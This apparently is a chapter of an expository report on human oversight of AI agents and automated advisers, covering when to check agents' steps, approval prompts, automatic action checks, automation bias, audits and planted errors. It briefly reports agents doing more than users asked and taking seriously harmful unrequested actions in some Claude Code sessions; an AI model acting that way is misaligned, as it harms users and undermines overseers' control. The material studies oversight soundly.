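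*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A user who looks only at the finished report has to find where the agent went wrong, then wait while it repeats most of the work. A question at the second step would have prevented this. But early checks interrupt the user, often when the agent has made no mistake. *LHAW* (2026) lists three drawbacks of interruptions: they take the user's attention, stop the work until she replies, and reduce her confidence in the agent if it asks too often.

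### How people deal with an agent's mistake

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each, for a total of 40 trials. The tasks were planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of their first task, but only the final result of the other four.

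Most participants dealt with mistakes in the same way. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they checked the agent's recorded steps in order from the first until they found the error (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction), and the agent repeated the work from that step onwards (redo). All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

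Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

### The expected time until the task is right

Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a formula for the time a task is likely to take. Suppose the user has confirmed the agent's work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time from there until the whole task is right is

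T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D + f + R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Time the user takes to check the work after step j |
| P | Probability that the agent got every step from i + 1 to j right |
| V(j) | Expected time from step j to the end if she places the remaining checks as well as possible |
| Q(m) | Probability that step m is the first wrong one |
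| D | Time she takes to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, one by one |
| f | Time she takes to tell the agent how to correct step m |
| R | Time the agent takes to repeat the steps from m to j |
| V(m − 1) | Expected time from the last right step to the end |

The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time wherever the checks are. Zhou and colleagues also drop f when they compare schedules, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

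To find the best place for the next check, the user needs V for the later steps, so the calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards. In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent carries out five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each check, each step the user inspects and each step the agent repeats takes one unit of time.

Once she has confirmed step 4, only step 5 is left, and she spends 1 checking it. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case she spends 1 inspecting it, the agent spends 1 repeating it, and she has to check it again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53. From step 3, she can check after both step 4 and step 5, for an expected 3.06, or only after step 5, for 2.39. The second is lower, so V(3) is 2.39. Working back to the start in the same way gives the whole table.

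| Last step confirmed | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.77 | **7.51** | 8.00 | 8.81 | 9.49 |
| 1 | – | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.90 | 6.14 |
| 2 | – | – | 3.72 | 3.55 | **3.22** |
| 3 | – | – | – | 3.06 | **2.39** |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | **1.53** |

The user should therefore check after step 2 and again after step 5, for an expected total of about 7.5. Checking after every step would take 9.0, and checking only at the end would take 9.7.

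If inspecting or repeating a step takes one unit, an error in a stretch of n steps takes n + 1 units to find and fix, wherever it falls. She inspects the steps up to and including the error, and the agent repeats the steps from the error onwards, so only the wrong step counts twice. An error in the first two steps takes 6 units if she first checks after five steps, but 3 if she checks after two. The early check is worthwhile because those two steps are the least reliable.

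The schedule can also change during the task. If the check after step 2 shows that step 2 was wrong, she knows that step 1 was right. Her next check should then come after step 3, although checking after step 2 again would be almost as good.

### Better agents and longer intervals

If every step in the example succeeds 99% of the time, a single check at the end gives an expected total of about 1.4 units, of which the check takes 1 and errors account for the rest. Adding another check would bring the total to at least 2 units, even if the agent made no mistakes. When all five steps are equally reliable, an intermediate check saves time only if each step succeeds less than about 92% of the time.

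Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps. With a success rate of 70% or less per step, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final one remained. When four steps in the middle of a task were more error-prone than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

A better agent may be given longer tasks, however. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. With the example's unit costs, the best interval between checks in a very long task is about 3 steps at 90% reliability, 10 steps at 99% and 32 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a hundredth therefore makes the interval only ten times as long, and if tasks become more than ten times as long over the same improvement, the user will make more checks per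 task.

Newer agents exceed the accuracy figures in the paper. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of about 30% on multi-step tests and mention GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as current models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the later Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The formula still works with better agents, but a schedule of checks that made sense in the experiment could waste time now. Users need current success rates for the steps in question, which they could update with Beta counts like the pump operator's.

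### An experiment with simulated agents

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, using simulated agents whose speed and mistakes the researchers controlled. Participants supervised the agents in shopping, image editing and the game Overcooked. For each task, they did one trial with checks scheduled by the model and one with a single check at the end. The researchers assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps.

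The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% in shopping, 7% in image editing and 16% in Overcooked. Participants checked more often, but each check took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis, and the agents spent 22% less time on repeated steps.

Intermediate checks saved time almost entirely when the error came early. They cut the time taken by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle. For late errors, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the user had already stopped to confirm correct steps.

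The size of the saving in real use is uncertain. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but agents with the assumed success rates would complete about a third of the tasks without any errors. In those tasks, extra checks only add time. But the researchers also spread the errors across early, middle and late steps, and in practice the first error is more likely to come early. In the image-editing task, about 46% of first errors would fall in the first four of the twelve steps and 22% in the last four.

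Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Participants didn't try any other schedule, so they may just have liked having some chance to intervene. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with randomly placed checks only in simulations, where it was slightly faster than random checks at their best frequency. When all steps are about equally reliable, choosing a sensible number of checks seems to matter more than exactly where they go.

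### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that each step is clearly right or wrong. In two hotel-booking trials, Zhou and colleagues' first participants didn't identify an error, partly because it was debatable whether the agent had made one. It had sometimes chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found in three user studies that people's standards for a correct result are subjective and change as they work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that an agent's choice can be reasonable and still need the user's judgment. The scheduler can't use success rates to predict when such a choice will arise. The agent should therefore ask about the hotel when it has found the options, rather than wait for the next scheduled check.

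The model also assumes that a user who checks will notice any error and find where it began. In three Overcooked trials, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs but often missed silent defects.

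The formula underestimates the damage from a missed error because, in the model, a passed check means that all earlier steps are right. Suppose the user checks after step 2 and overlooks an error in step 1. If the final result looks wrong, she will start her search at step 3, and repeating the steps from there won't remove the error. An intermediate check that is too superficial to expose mistakes can therefore make them harder to diagnose later.

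The model counts only time, and it treats a minute of the agent's work the same as a minute of the user's. Participants in the experiment watched a loading screen while the agent worked, which took up 78% of the total time. Someone at work could do something else while waiting. If the user loses no time to repeated steps in the five-step example, the best schedule becomes a single check at the end, with an expected total of 4.96 units of time, compared with 5.07 for the best schedule that includes an earlier check. Including the effort of returning to an interrupted task would favor the single check even more.

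### Actions that nobody can undo

Finding an error in a table late wastes time, but checking a payment after the agent has sent it to the wrong person can't prevent the loss. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that checks should come before consequential changes that are hard to reverse.

Zhou and colleagues' schedule can't ensure that the user sees an irreversible action before the agent carries it out, even if that step is given an enormous redo cost. In their model, the user inspects the result of a step that the agent has already carried out. A higher redo cost might lead to a check on the preceding steps, but not on the proposed action itself. Zhou and colleagues recognise that errors can cause financial loss or permanently delete files, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

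Suppose an agent that maintains the pump's monitoring system is about to permanently delete old sensor records. Such deletions are right 99% of the time, but a wrong one loses 1,000 units. A check that costs 6 units and stops 80% of wrong deletions saves 8 units on average, provided it never stops a right one. The check is therefore worth making, but only before the deletion. A schedule based only on time could easily omit it because the step succeeds so often.

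The same calculation might not justify a check on every routine e-mail, even though nobody can unsend one. But people seldom know an agent's error rate for rare and serious actions, so a fixed rule that the agent must ask first is sensible where the harm could be large. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting human decision points by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. An agent's good record on reversible edits is weak evidence of how it will handle payments or deletions, so that record shouldn't automatically relax the checks on those actions.

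Checking irreversible actions may require few interruptions. Anthropic used its AI model Claude to classify nearly a million actions that software had taken through the company's public API, and Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. Claude had limited context for each action, so the true share could be different. The estimate also covers many kinds of work, and an agent that answers customers' emails would have to stop much more often than one that edits code.

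The user also needs to understand what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt contained too little information, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the user's files. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

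### Approving, auto-approving and interrupting

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, so in principle the user can check every risky step beforehand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

Users seem to turn the prompts off more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

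People may become careless about approvals. Anthropic suggests that an approval rate of 97% means many users click without reading, and paid testers in its study approved most of the dangerous commands that researchers slipped into the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If so, a system that learns from past approvals which actions to allow would wrongly treat those approvals as signs of trust. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involve users who had approved everything automatically. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

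The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If 99% of commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do object when asked about a different kind of decision. Some of those rejections must reflect users' preferences as well as mistakes in the plans. Plans are still worth checking, because they come before any step has gone wrong, and Zhou and colleagues found that catching early errors saved the most.

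The rise in interruptions may instead mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when they see a problem, which is the explanation Anthropic favours. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 57% watched their agents' output and intervened when needed, mainly when the agent departed from the task. They wanted agents to pause at similar points. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

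Permission prompts often appear in the wrong places to serve as checks. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the participants had asked. A prompt triggered by a certain type of command won't stop an agent from rewriting a file that the user never meant it to touch.

We can't tell from Anthropic's figures which reading is right. They are averages for groups of users, so the people who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The data on automatic approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and may have differed from other users from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so new users who wanted fewer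 prompts may have taken a while to change the setting.

Independent data suggest that users remain involved, but often after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026) examines real coding sessions, numbering 6,000 according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. They corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts, even when it wrote all the code. This counts against the idea that people simply accept whatever an agent produces. But a correction after the turn comes late and can involve diagnosis and repeated work, and it shows only that users noticed something they disliked.

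Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* found that users interrupted more often than the agent asked, with the agent asking in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. The results may differ because the two collections contain different kinds of users and tasks. Until it is clearer how reliably agents ask when they should, users can't safely assume that an agent has no problems just because it hasn't asked.

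Counts of approvals and interruptions also leave out much of what users do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. A developer who restricts an agent to a copy of the files can reasonably approve every edit to that copy without reviewing it, then check the changes before applying them to the original.

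Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, in which a separate program reviews each action and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent asks the user for permission again. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is only moderate evidence that the automatic check is safer, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

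## Finding out whether the checking still works

When users approve nearly all of an agent's requests, as Claude Code's users do, they may be checking carefully or not at all. To find out which, a supervisor has to look at what users did with the requests they should have refused.

### What a supervisor needs to count

Suppose a plant's operators receive 1,000 warnings in a year, of which 50 are wrong. They check 600 warnings, but these include only 20 of the wrong ones, and they catch 12 of those 20. They also reject 19 correct warnings.

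| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations checked | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Share of wrong ones checked | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Share of wrong ones caught (catch rate) | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Share of right ones rejected | 19 of 950 | 2% |
| Time per check | 50 hours for 600 checks | 5 minutes |

The operators miss three-quarters of the errors, though a supervisor who saw only their 60% checking rate could easily assume they catch most of them. They also choose what to check worse than chance would, checking 61% of the correct warnings but only 40% of the wrong ones. If they picked 600 warnings at random, they would check about 30 wrong ones and, at their present success rate, catch 18. This can happen when operators check the warnings that look odd and most of the wrong ones look ordinary.

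The supervisor can also use the counts to estimate how much better checking or more checking would help. If the operators caught every wrong warning they checked, they would catch 20 instead of 12. If they checked all 1,000 warnings with their current accuracy, they would catch 30, but this would take another 33 hours. The supervisor also needs to know what share of right warnings the operators reject, because they could catch every error by rejecting every warning.

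The approval rate can't replace these measures. The operators accept 969 of the 1,000 warnings, or 96.9%. Perfect operators would accept 95%, but so would operators who rejected 50 correct warnings and no wrong ones. If the approval rate rose from 95% to 97%, the machine might have improved or the checking might have got worse.

### Three ways an error gets through

The operators accept 38 wrong warnings, 30 of them without checking the gauge. In the other eight cases, an operator checks the gauge and still shuts down a healthy pump. Assuming the gauge is right, the operator either misses what it shows or sees that it contradicts the warning and follows the warning anyway.

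| Failure | At the pump | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| No check | She never looks at the gauge | Records show no visit to the gauge |
| Result missed | She looks but doesn't notice that the reading contradicts the warning | She visited the gauge but can't say what it showed, or gets it wrong |
| Error seen, recommendation followed | She notices the contradiction and shuts the pump down | She reports the contradicting reading correctly |

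To tell whether the operator missed the gauge reading or overrode it, the supervisor can ask her for the reading straight after the decision, or have her write it down beforehand. Following a warning despite a contradictory reading can be sensible if she was already almost certain the warning was right. But she may also have followed it because rejecting a warning means filling in a long form, or because she feared blame if the pump failed.

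Each failure needs a different remedy. More time or fewer warnings may help operators who don't check, while a clearer gauge may help those who check but miss the result. An order to check more wouldn't help an operator who already sees that the gauge contradicts the warning and obeys the warning anyway.

### The early automation-bias experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't signal it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. Commission errors can therefore come from any of the three failures at the pump.

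In the first experiment, 80 students did a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

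Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and those without it to 83.7. A supervisor who measured only overall performance would have seen an improvement and missed the weaker checking. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Asking them how reliable they thought it was would therefore have given little warning of how often they followed its mistakes.

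Skitka then examined whether people follow wrong instructions because they don't look at other evidence or because they see it and discount it. Seventy students read about an aircraft with an engine problem, where the computer indicated that one engine was at fault and the gauges indicated the other. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which gave the reliability of both sources. On average, they showed no preference for the computer, and when one source was more reliable, they usually followed it.

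Skitka concludes that people in the simulations had probably failed to look at the other instruments. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The story gave the students both sources and nothing else to do, so it shows that people can weigh the evidence sensibly when they have it. It doesn't show whether a busy student with a joystick never looked at the gauge or glanced at it and missed the reading. To find out, researchers would need to record where people looked and ask them what they had seen.

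### Checking values extracted by an AI

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a much larger experiment with planted errors. The 2,784 participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They measured performance on the last seven of ten tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

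Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, but their success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions counted. Everyone had the evidence and the rules on the screen, so those who missed these errors may have checked the figures and still got them wrong.

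In one case the AI's figure was correct, but participants had to know two ways of accounting for electricity to recognise this, and 79% of them rejected it. A supervisor who counted rejections as successful checks would have wrongly concluded that the participants were highly vigilant.

The time participants spent on a check had almost no correlation with their accuracy. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. In a model that accounted for their backgrounds, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more right figures. A supervisor can use time per check to estimate the cost of checking, but longer checks aren't necessarily more accurate.

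The researchers also made some participants type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the fuller model. The extra typing made people less willing to reject a figure, but not clearly better or worse at judging it. Whether that does harm depends on how much is lost by accepting a wrong figure and by rejecting a right one. An employer who wants to catch more errors could have one group flag the figures and another correct them, as *Bias in the Loop* suggests, but this would take a second group's time.

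### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Their three main experiments and a small online replication included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short justification either way.

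In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

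Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, and they count each wrong answer followed as an instance. But some people who gave the same tempting wrong answer as the chatbot had probably thought about the puzzle and reached that answer themselves, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as that group, about 54% of them would have been wrong anyway. The wrong advice raised this to roughly 81%, which is still a large effect, but the share of wrong answers followed doesn't measure how many people failed to check.

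Across all the experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and gave a different wrong answer in 7.1%. So rejecting an error doesn't always lead to the right decision. At the pump, rejecting a false shutdown warning is enough, but a reviewer who finds a mistake in a report also has to know how to correct it.

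### What people say they would accept

Experiments like these record what people do with wrong answers, which can be quite different from what they say in a survey about their trust or their habits.

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people, mostly students and researchers, after they had spent about 15 minutes with an AI system that helps write reviews of published research. The system stops at several points until the user approves its work. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

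People who trust a summary may still check it before publishing it under their own names, much as Pyae's chatbot users said they did. The high trust ratings therefore may not show the willingness to accept unverified text that Islam and colleagues infer from them. The survey didn't measure how many wrong summaries people accepted, and no participant completed a full review. Its results are still a reason to test whether users read what they approve at the system's stopping points.

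Pilots have given conflicting accounts of how well crews check the automation. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 airline pilots, and many described checks such as comparing the computer's fuel and arrival figures with their own. But one pilot who assessed other crews in flight wrote that most of those he flew with didn't back up the automation with raw data. He may have had unusually high standards, and the pilots who described their habits may have been the most careful. Only a record of what crews do in flight could show how common these checks are.

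### Random audits

In real work, supervisors don't know which recommendations are wrong, so they can't calculate the catch rate from ordinary records. They can estimate it by examining a random sample of accepted recommendations more thoroughly than the operators did.

At the plant, the operators accepted 969 warnings, of which 38 were wrong. An audit of 100 of the accepted warnings would find about four wrong ones on average, so the supervisor would estimate that about 39 had got through in total. The operators rejected only 31 warnings, so the supervisor could examine them all and find the 12 errors the operators caught. That gives an estimated catch rate of about 24%. But the audit could easily find as few as one wrong warning or as many as eight by chance, and the estimated catch rate would then be 55% or 13%.

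If each thorough examination took 20 minutes, the audit of 100 warnings would take about 33 hours, compared with the 50 hours operators spend on all their checks. This time is easier to justify if the audit also uncovers a fault in the machine. Some audits need evidence that soon disappears. A crew that opens a pump a month later may not be able to tell whether it was faulty on the day of the warning.

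The auditor needs an independent source as much as the operator does. *Bias in the Loop* warns that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestion. An auditor should therefore form a judgment before seeing the machine's answer or the operator's decision.

A second, independent reading can find errors that clinicians missed in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of the cases. Someone other than the clinician who accepted the machine's reading has to establish the right diagnosis independently.

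### Planted errors

A supervisor can also insert known errors among the real recommendations, as the experimenters did, and count how many the operators catch. If they catch 12 of 50, the catch rate is again 24%, but their true rate could reasonably be from 14% to 37%. A plant would need to insert several hundred warnings to detect a modest change from year to year.

Planted errors measure the catch rate for real errors only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82% of swapped digits but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules, so a test using only swapped digits would have missed this weakness. The best source for planted errors is a collection of the machine's past mistakes, including those that people missed at the time.

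Planting errors can also change the behavior the test is meant to measure. Adding 50 false warnings to the original 1,000 raises the share of wrong ones from 5% to 9.5%. Operators who notice this may check more, and the supervisor would then overestimate how well they check when no errors are planted. An employer might welcome the extra checking, but would have to keep planting errors to maintain it.

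A planted error can do damage if nobody stops it. With a catch rate of 24%, operators would act on 38 of the 50 false warnings, and at 100 units per needless shutdown the plant would lose 3,800 units. The software therefore has to block the shutdown and reveal the test once the operator has decided. If that isn't possible, the test should be run in a simulator, though operators may be more alert there than usual. Even harmless tests take up working time and can delay the response to a real fault.

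None of the experiments described here tested audits or planted errors as remedies in everyday work. The main reason to use them is the information they provide. They may also improve checking, but that probably depends on whether operators learn what they missed.

### Learning about the machine's failures

Training can show people that a machine makes mistakes before they have to rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied this in a process-control task where people supervised a simulated technical system. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who had experienced the support system's errors in training later relied on it less and checked it more. The training benefits people who would otherwise not have checked, but it doesn't guarantee that they will catch the next error. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people consulted the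 necessary information and still followed wrong advice.

Being shown errors may not be enough to make people check more carefully. In *Bias in the Loop*, the AI's first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all correct for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven. One possible explanation is that people don't learn from errors they don't notice.

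In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct one. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

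Because participants got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. In *Bias in the Loop*, offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. That suggests feedback may have mattered more, although the two studies used quite different tasks and payments. An employer can give such feedback after an audit or a planted error, but not on every decision, because it would already need to know the right answers.

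Warning people about their own habits takes less effort than training them with failures. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students did the flying task alone or in pairs, and the aid gave six wrong instructions.

| What the students heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to rely on such aids too much and make specific errors | 2.59 |

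Only the explanation of over-reliance made a statistically significant difference. Even then, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error.

Training people on failures can also make them distrust a good machine. Suppose the pump operator starts with eight right warnings and two wrong ones, and her trainer shows her three more failures. If she counts them like any others, her trust falls from 0.80 to about 0.62. She then needs 29 right warnings in a row, instead of seven, before a check costing 6 stops being worthwhile. If 95% of warnings are right, each of the 22 extra checks loses her 5.8 on average, or about 128 in total. If a sensor drifted and only 60% were right, checking would recover that loss within six warnings.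 Trainers should tell operators how common failures are in normal use, so that they don't mistake the exercise for the machine's usual record.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

A person who writes down her own judgment before seeing the machine's answer can't simply adopt that answer. Islam and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which prompting people to think more analytically about an AI's output reduced over-reliance. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, answering first also reduced over-reliance under time pressure, but each answer took about a third longer.

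The record also helps the supervisor identify what went wrong. If an operator wrote that the pump was sound and then obeyed a false warning, the warning changed a correct judgment. If she had already concluded that the pump was faulty, she would probably have made the mistake without the warning, and the remedy is better evidence or training in diagnosis.

If operators spent three minutes writing down a first judgment before seeing each of 1,000 warnings, it would take them 50 hours, as much as they now spend on checking. Requiring this for a random tenth of the warnings would take five hours and still show how often the advice changes their minds. For an urgent fault, delaying the warning until the operator has written a judgment could do more harm than the check prevents.

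Some of the pilots in Bhana's survey used a quicker method, saying aloud what the display showed after each change so that the other pilot would look too. A call-out takes a few seconds and gives evidence that the pilot took in the reading. But people can get into the habit of saying the expected words without looking, so a supervisor would still need to compare some call-outs with the instruments.

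### Responsibility and second reviewers

Employers often try to improve checking by making a named person responsible for the result. Kupfer and colleagues tested a mild form of this in personnel selection. Participants chose job applicants with help from an AI system that showed its recommendations on a dashboard. Some received only general information, some also learned that the system could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision.

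Participants who learned about possible errors checked more than those given general information and rated their own decisions more highly. Participants who were reminded of their responsibility did not check more. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This is only a correlation, and careful people may both check more and choose better. A reminder that increases checking may therefore improve decisions less than the correlation suggests.

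Kupfer and colleagues also cite an earlier flight simulation in which holding people responsible for performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. People may respond more when they expect someone to examine a particular result than when they read a general statement about responsibility. Such a statement takes almost no time to give, but examining results requires something like an audit. Responsibility could also make operators follow the machine more often if they are blamed only for rejecting correct warnings.

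Adding a second reviewer is much more expensive, since it can double the labour, and it may not catch more errors. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The second student watched the same screen and also had multiplication problems to do, so a reviewer with a separate source and more time might do better.

### When less checking is sensible

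Operators who check less than before may be responding sensibly to a reliable machine. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that definitions of complacency generally require monitoring to fall below an appropriate level and lead to failures. A supervisor therefore has to work out how much checking would be worthwhile before calling operators complacent.

At the plant, 95% of warnings are right. At that accuracy, and with the original pump losses, a check costing 6 isn't worthwhile. The 600 checks cost 3,600. They prevent 12 needless shutdowns, which saves 1,200, but they also lead operators to reject 19 right warnings, which loses 760. The plant would be 3,160 better off if operators accepted every warning, even though their catch rate would fall to zero.

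If a needless shutdown cost 500 instead of 100, the same checks would save 6,000 and leave the plant 1,640 better off than with no checks. Following the independent gauge on every warning would leave it 10,200 better off. A catch rate of 24% would then be a serious problem, even though the machine would be just as reliable as before.

The argument for checking less also depends on the machine staying reliable, and operators who have stopped checking can't tell whether it has. A small audit can detect a decline at a much lower cost than routine checks. Suppose the supervisor has experts examine 50 random warnings out of each 1,000 and investigates the system if six or more are wrong. If the share of wrong warnings rises from 5% to 15%, this rule has about a 78% chance of detecting the change. If the share stays at 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. At 20 units per examination, the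 audit costs 1,000 units per 1,000 warnings. If the change went unnoticed and operators kept accepting every warning, the plant would lose another 10,000 units per 1,000 warnings at the original prices.

Such an audit works poorly for rare errors. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, an audit of 50 will find no errors about 95% of the time. When a single missed error could be disastrous, planting errors in a simulator is more useful, because the supervisor can see how people respond without waiting for the machine to fail.
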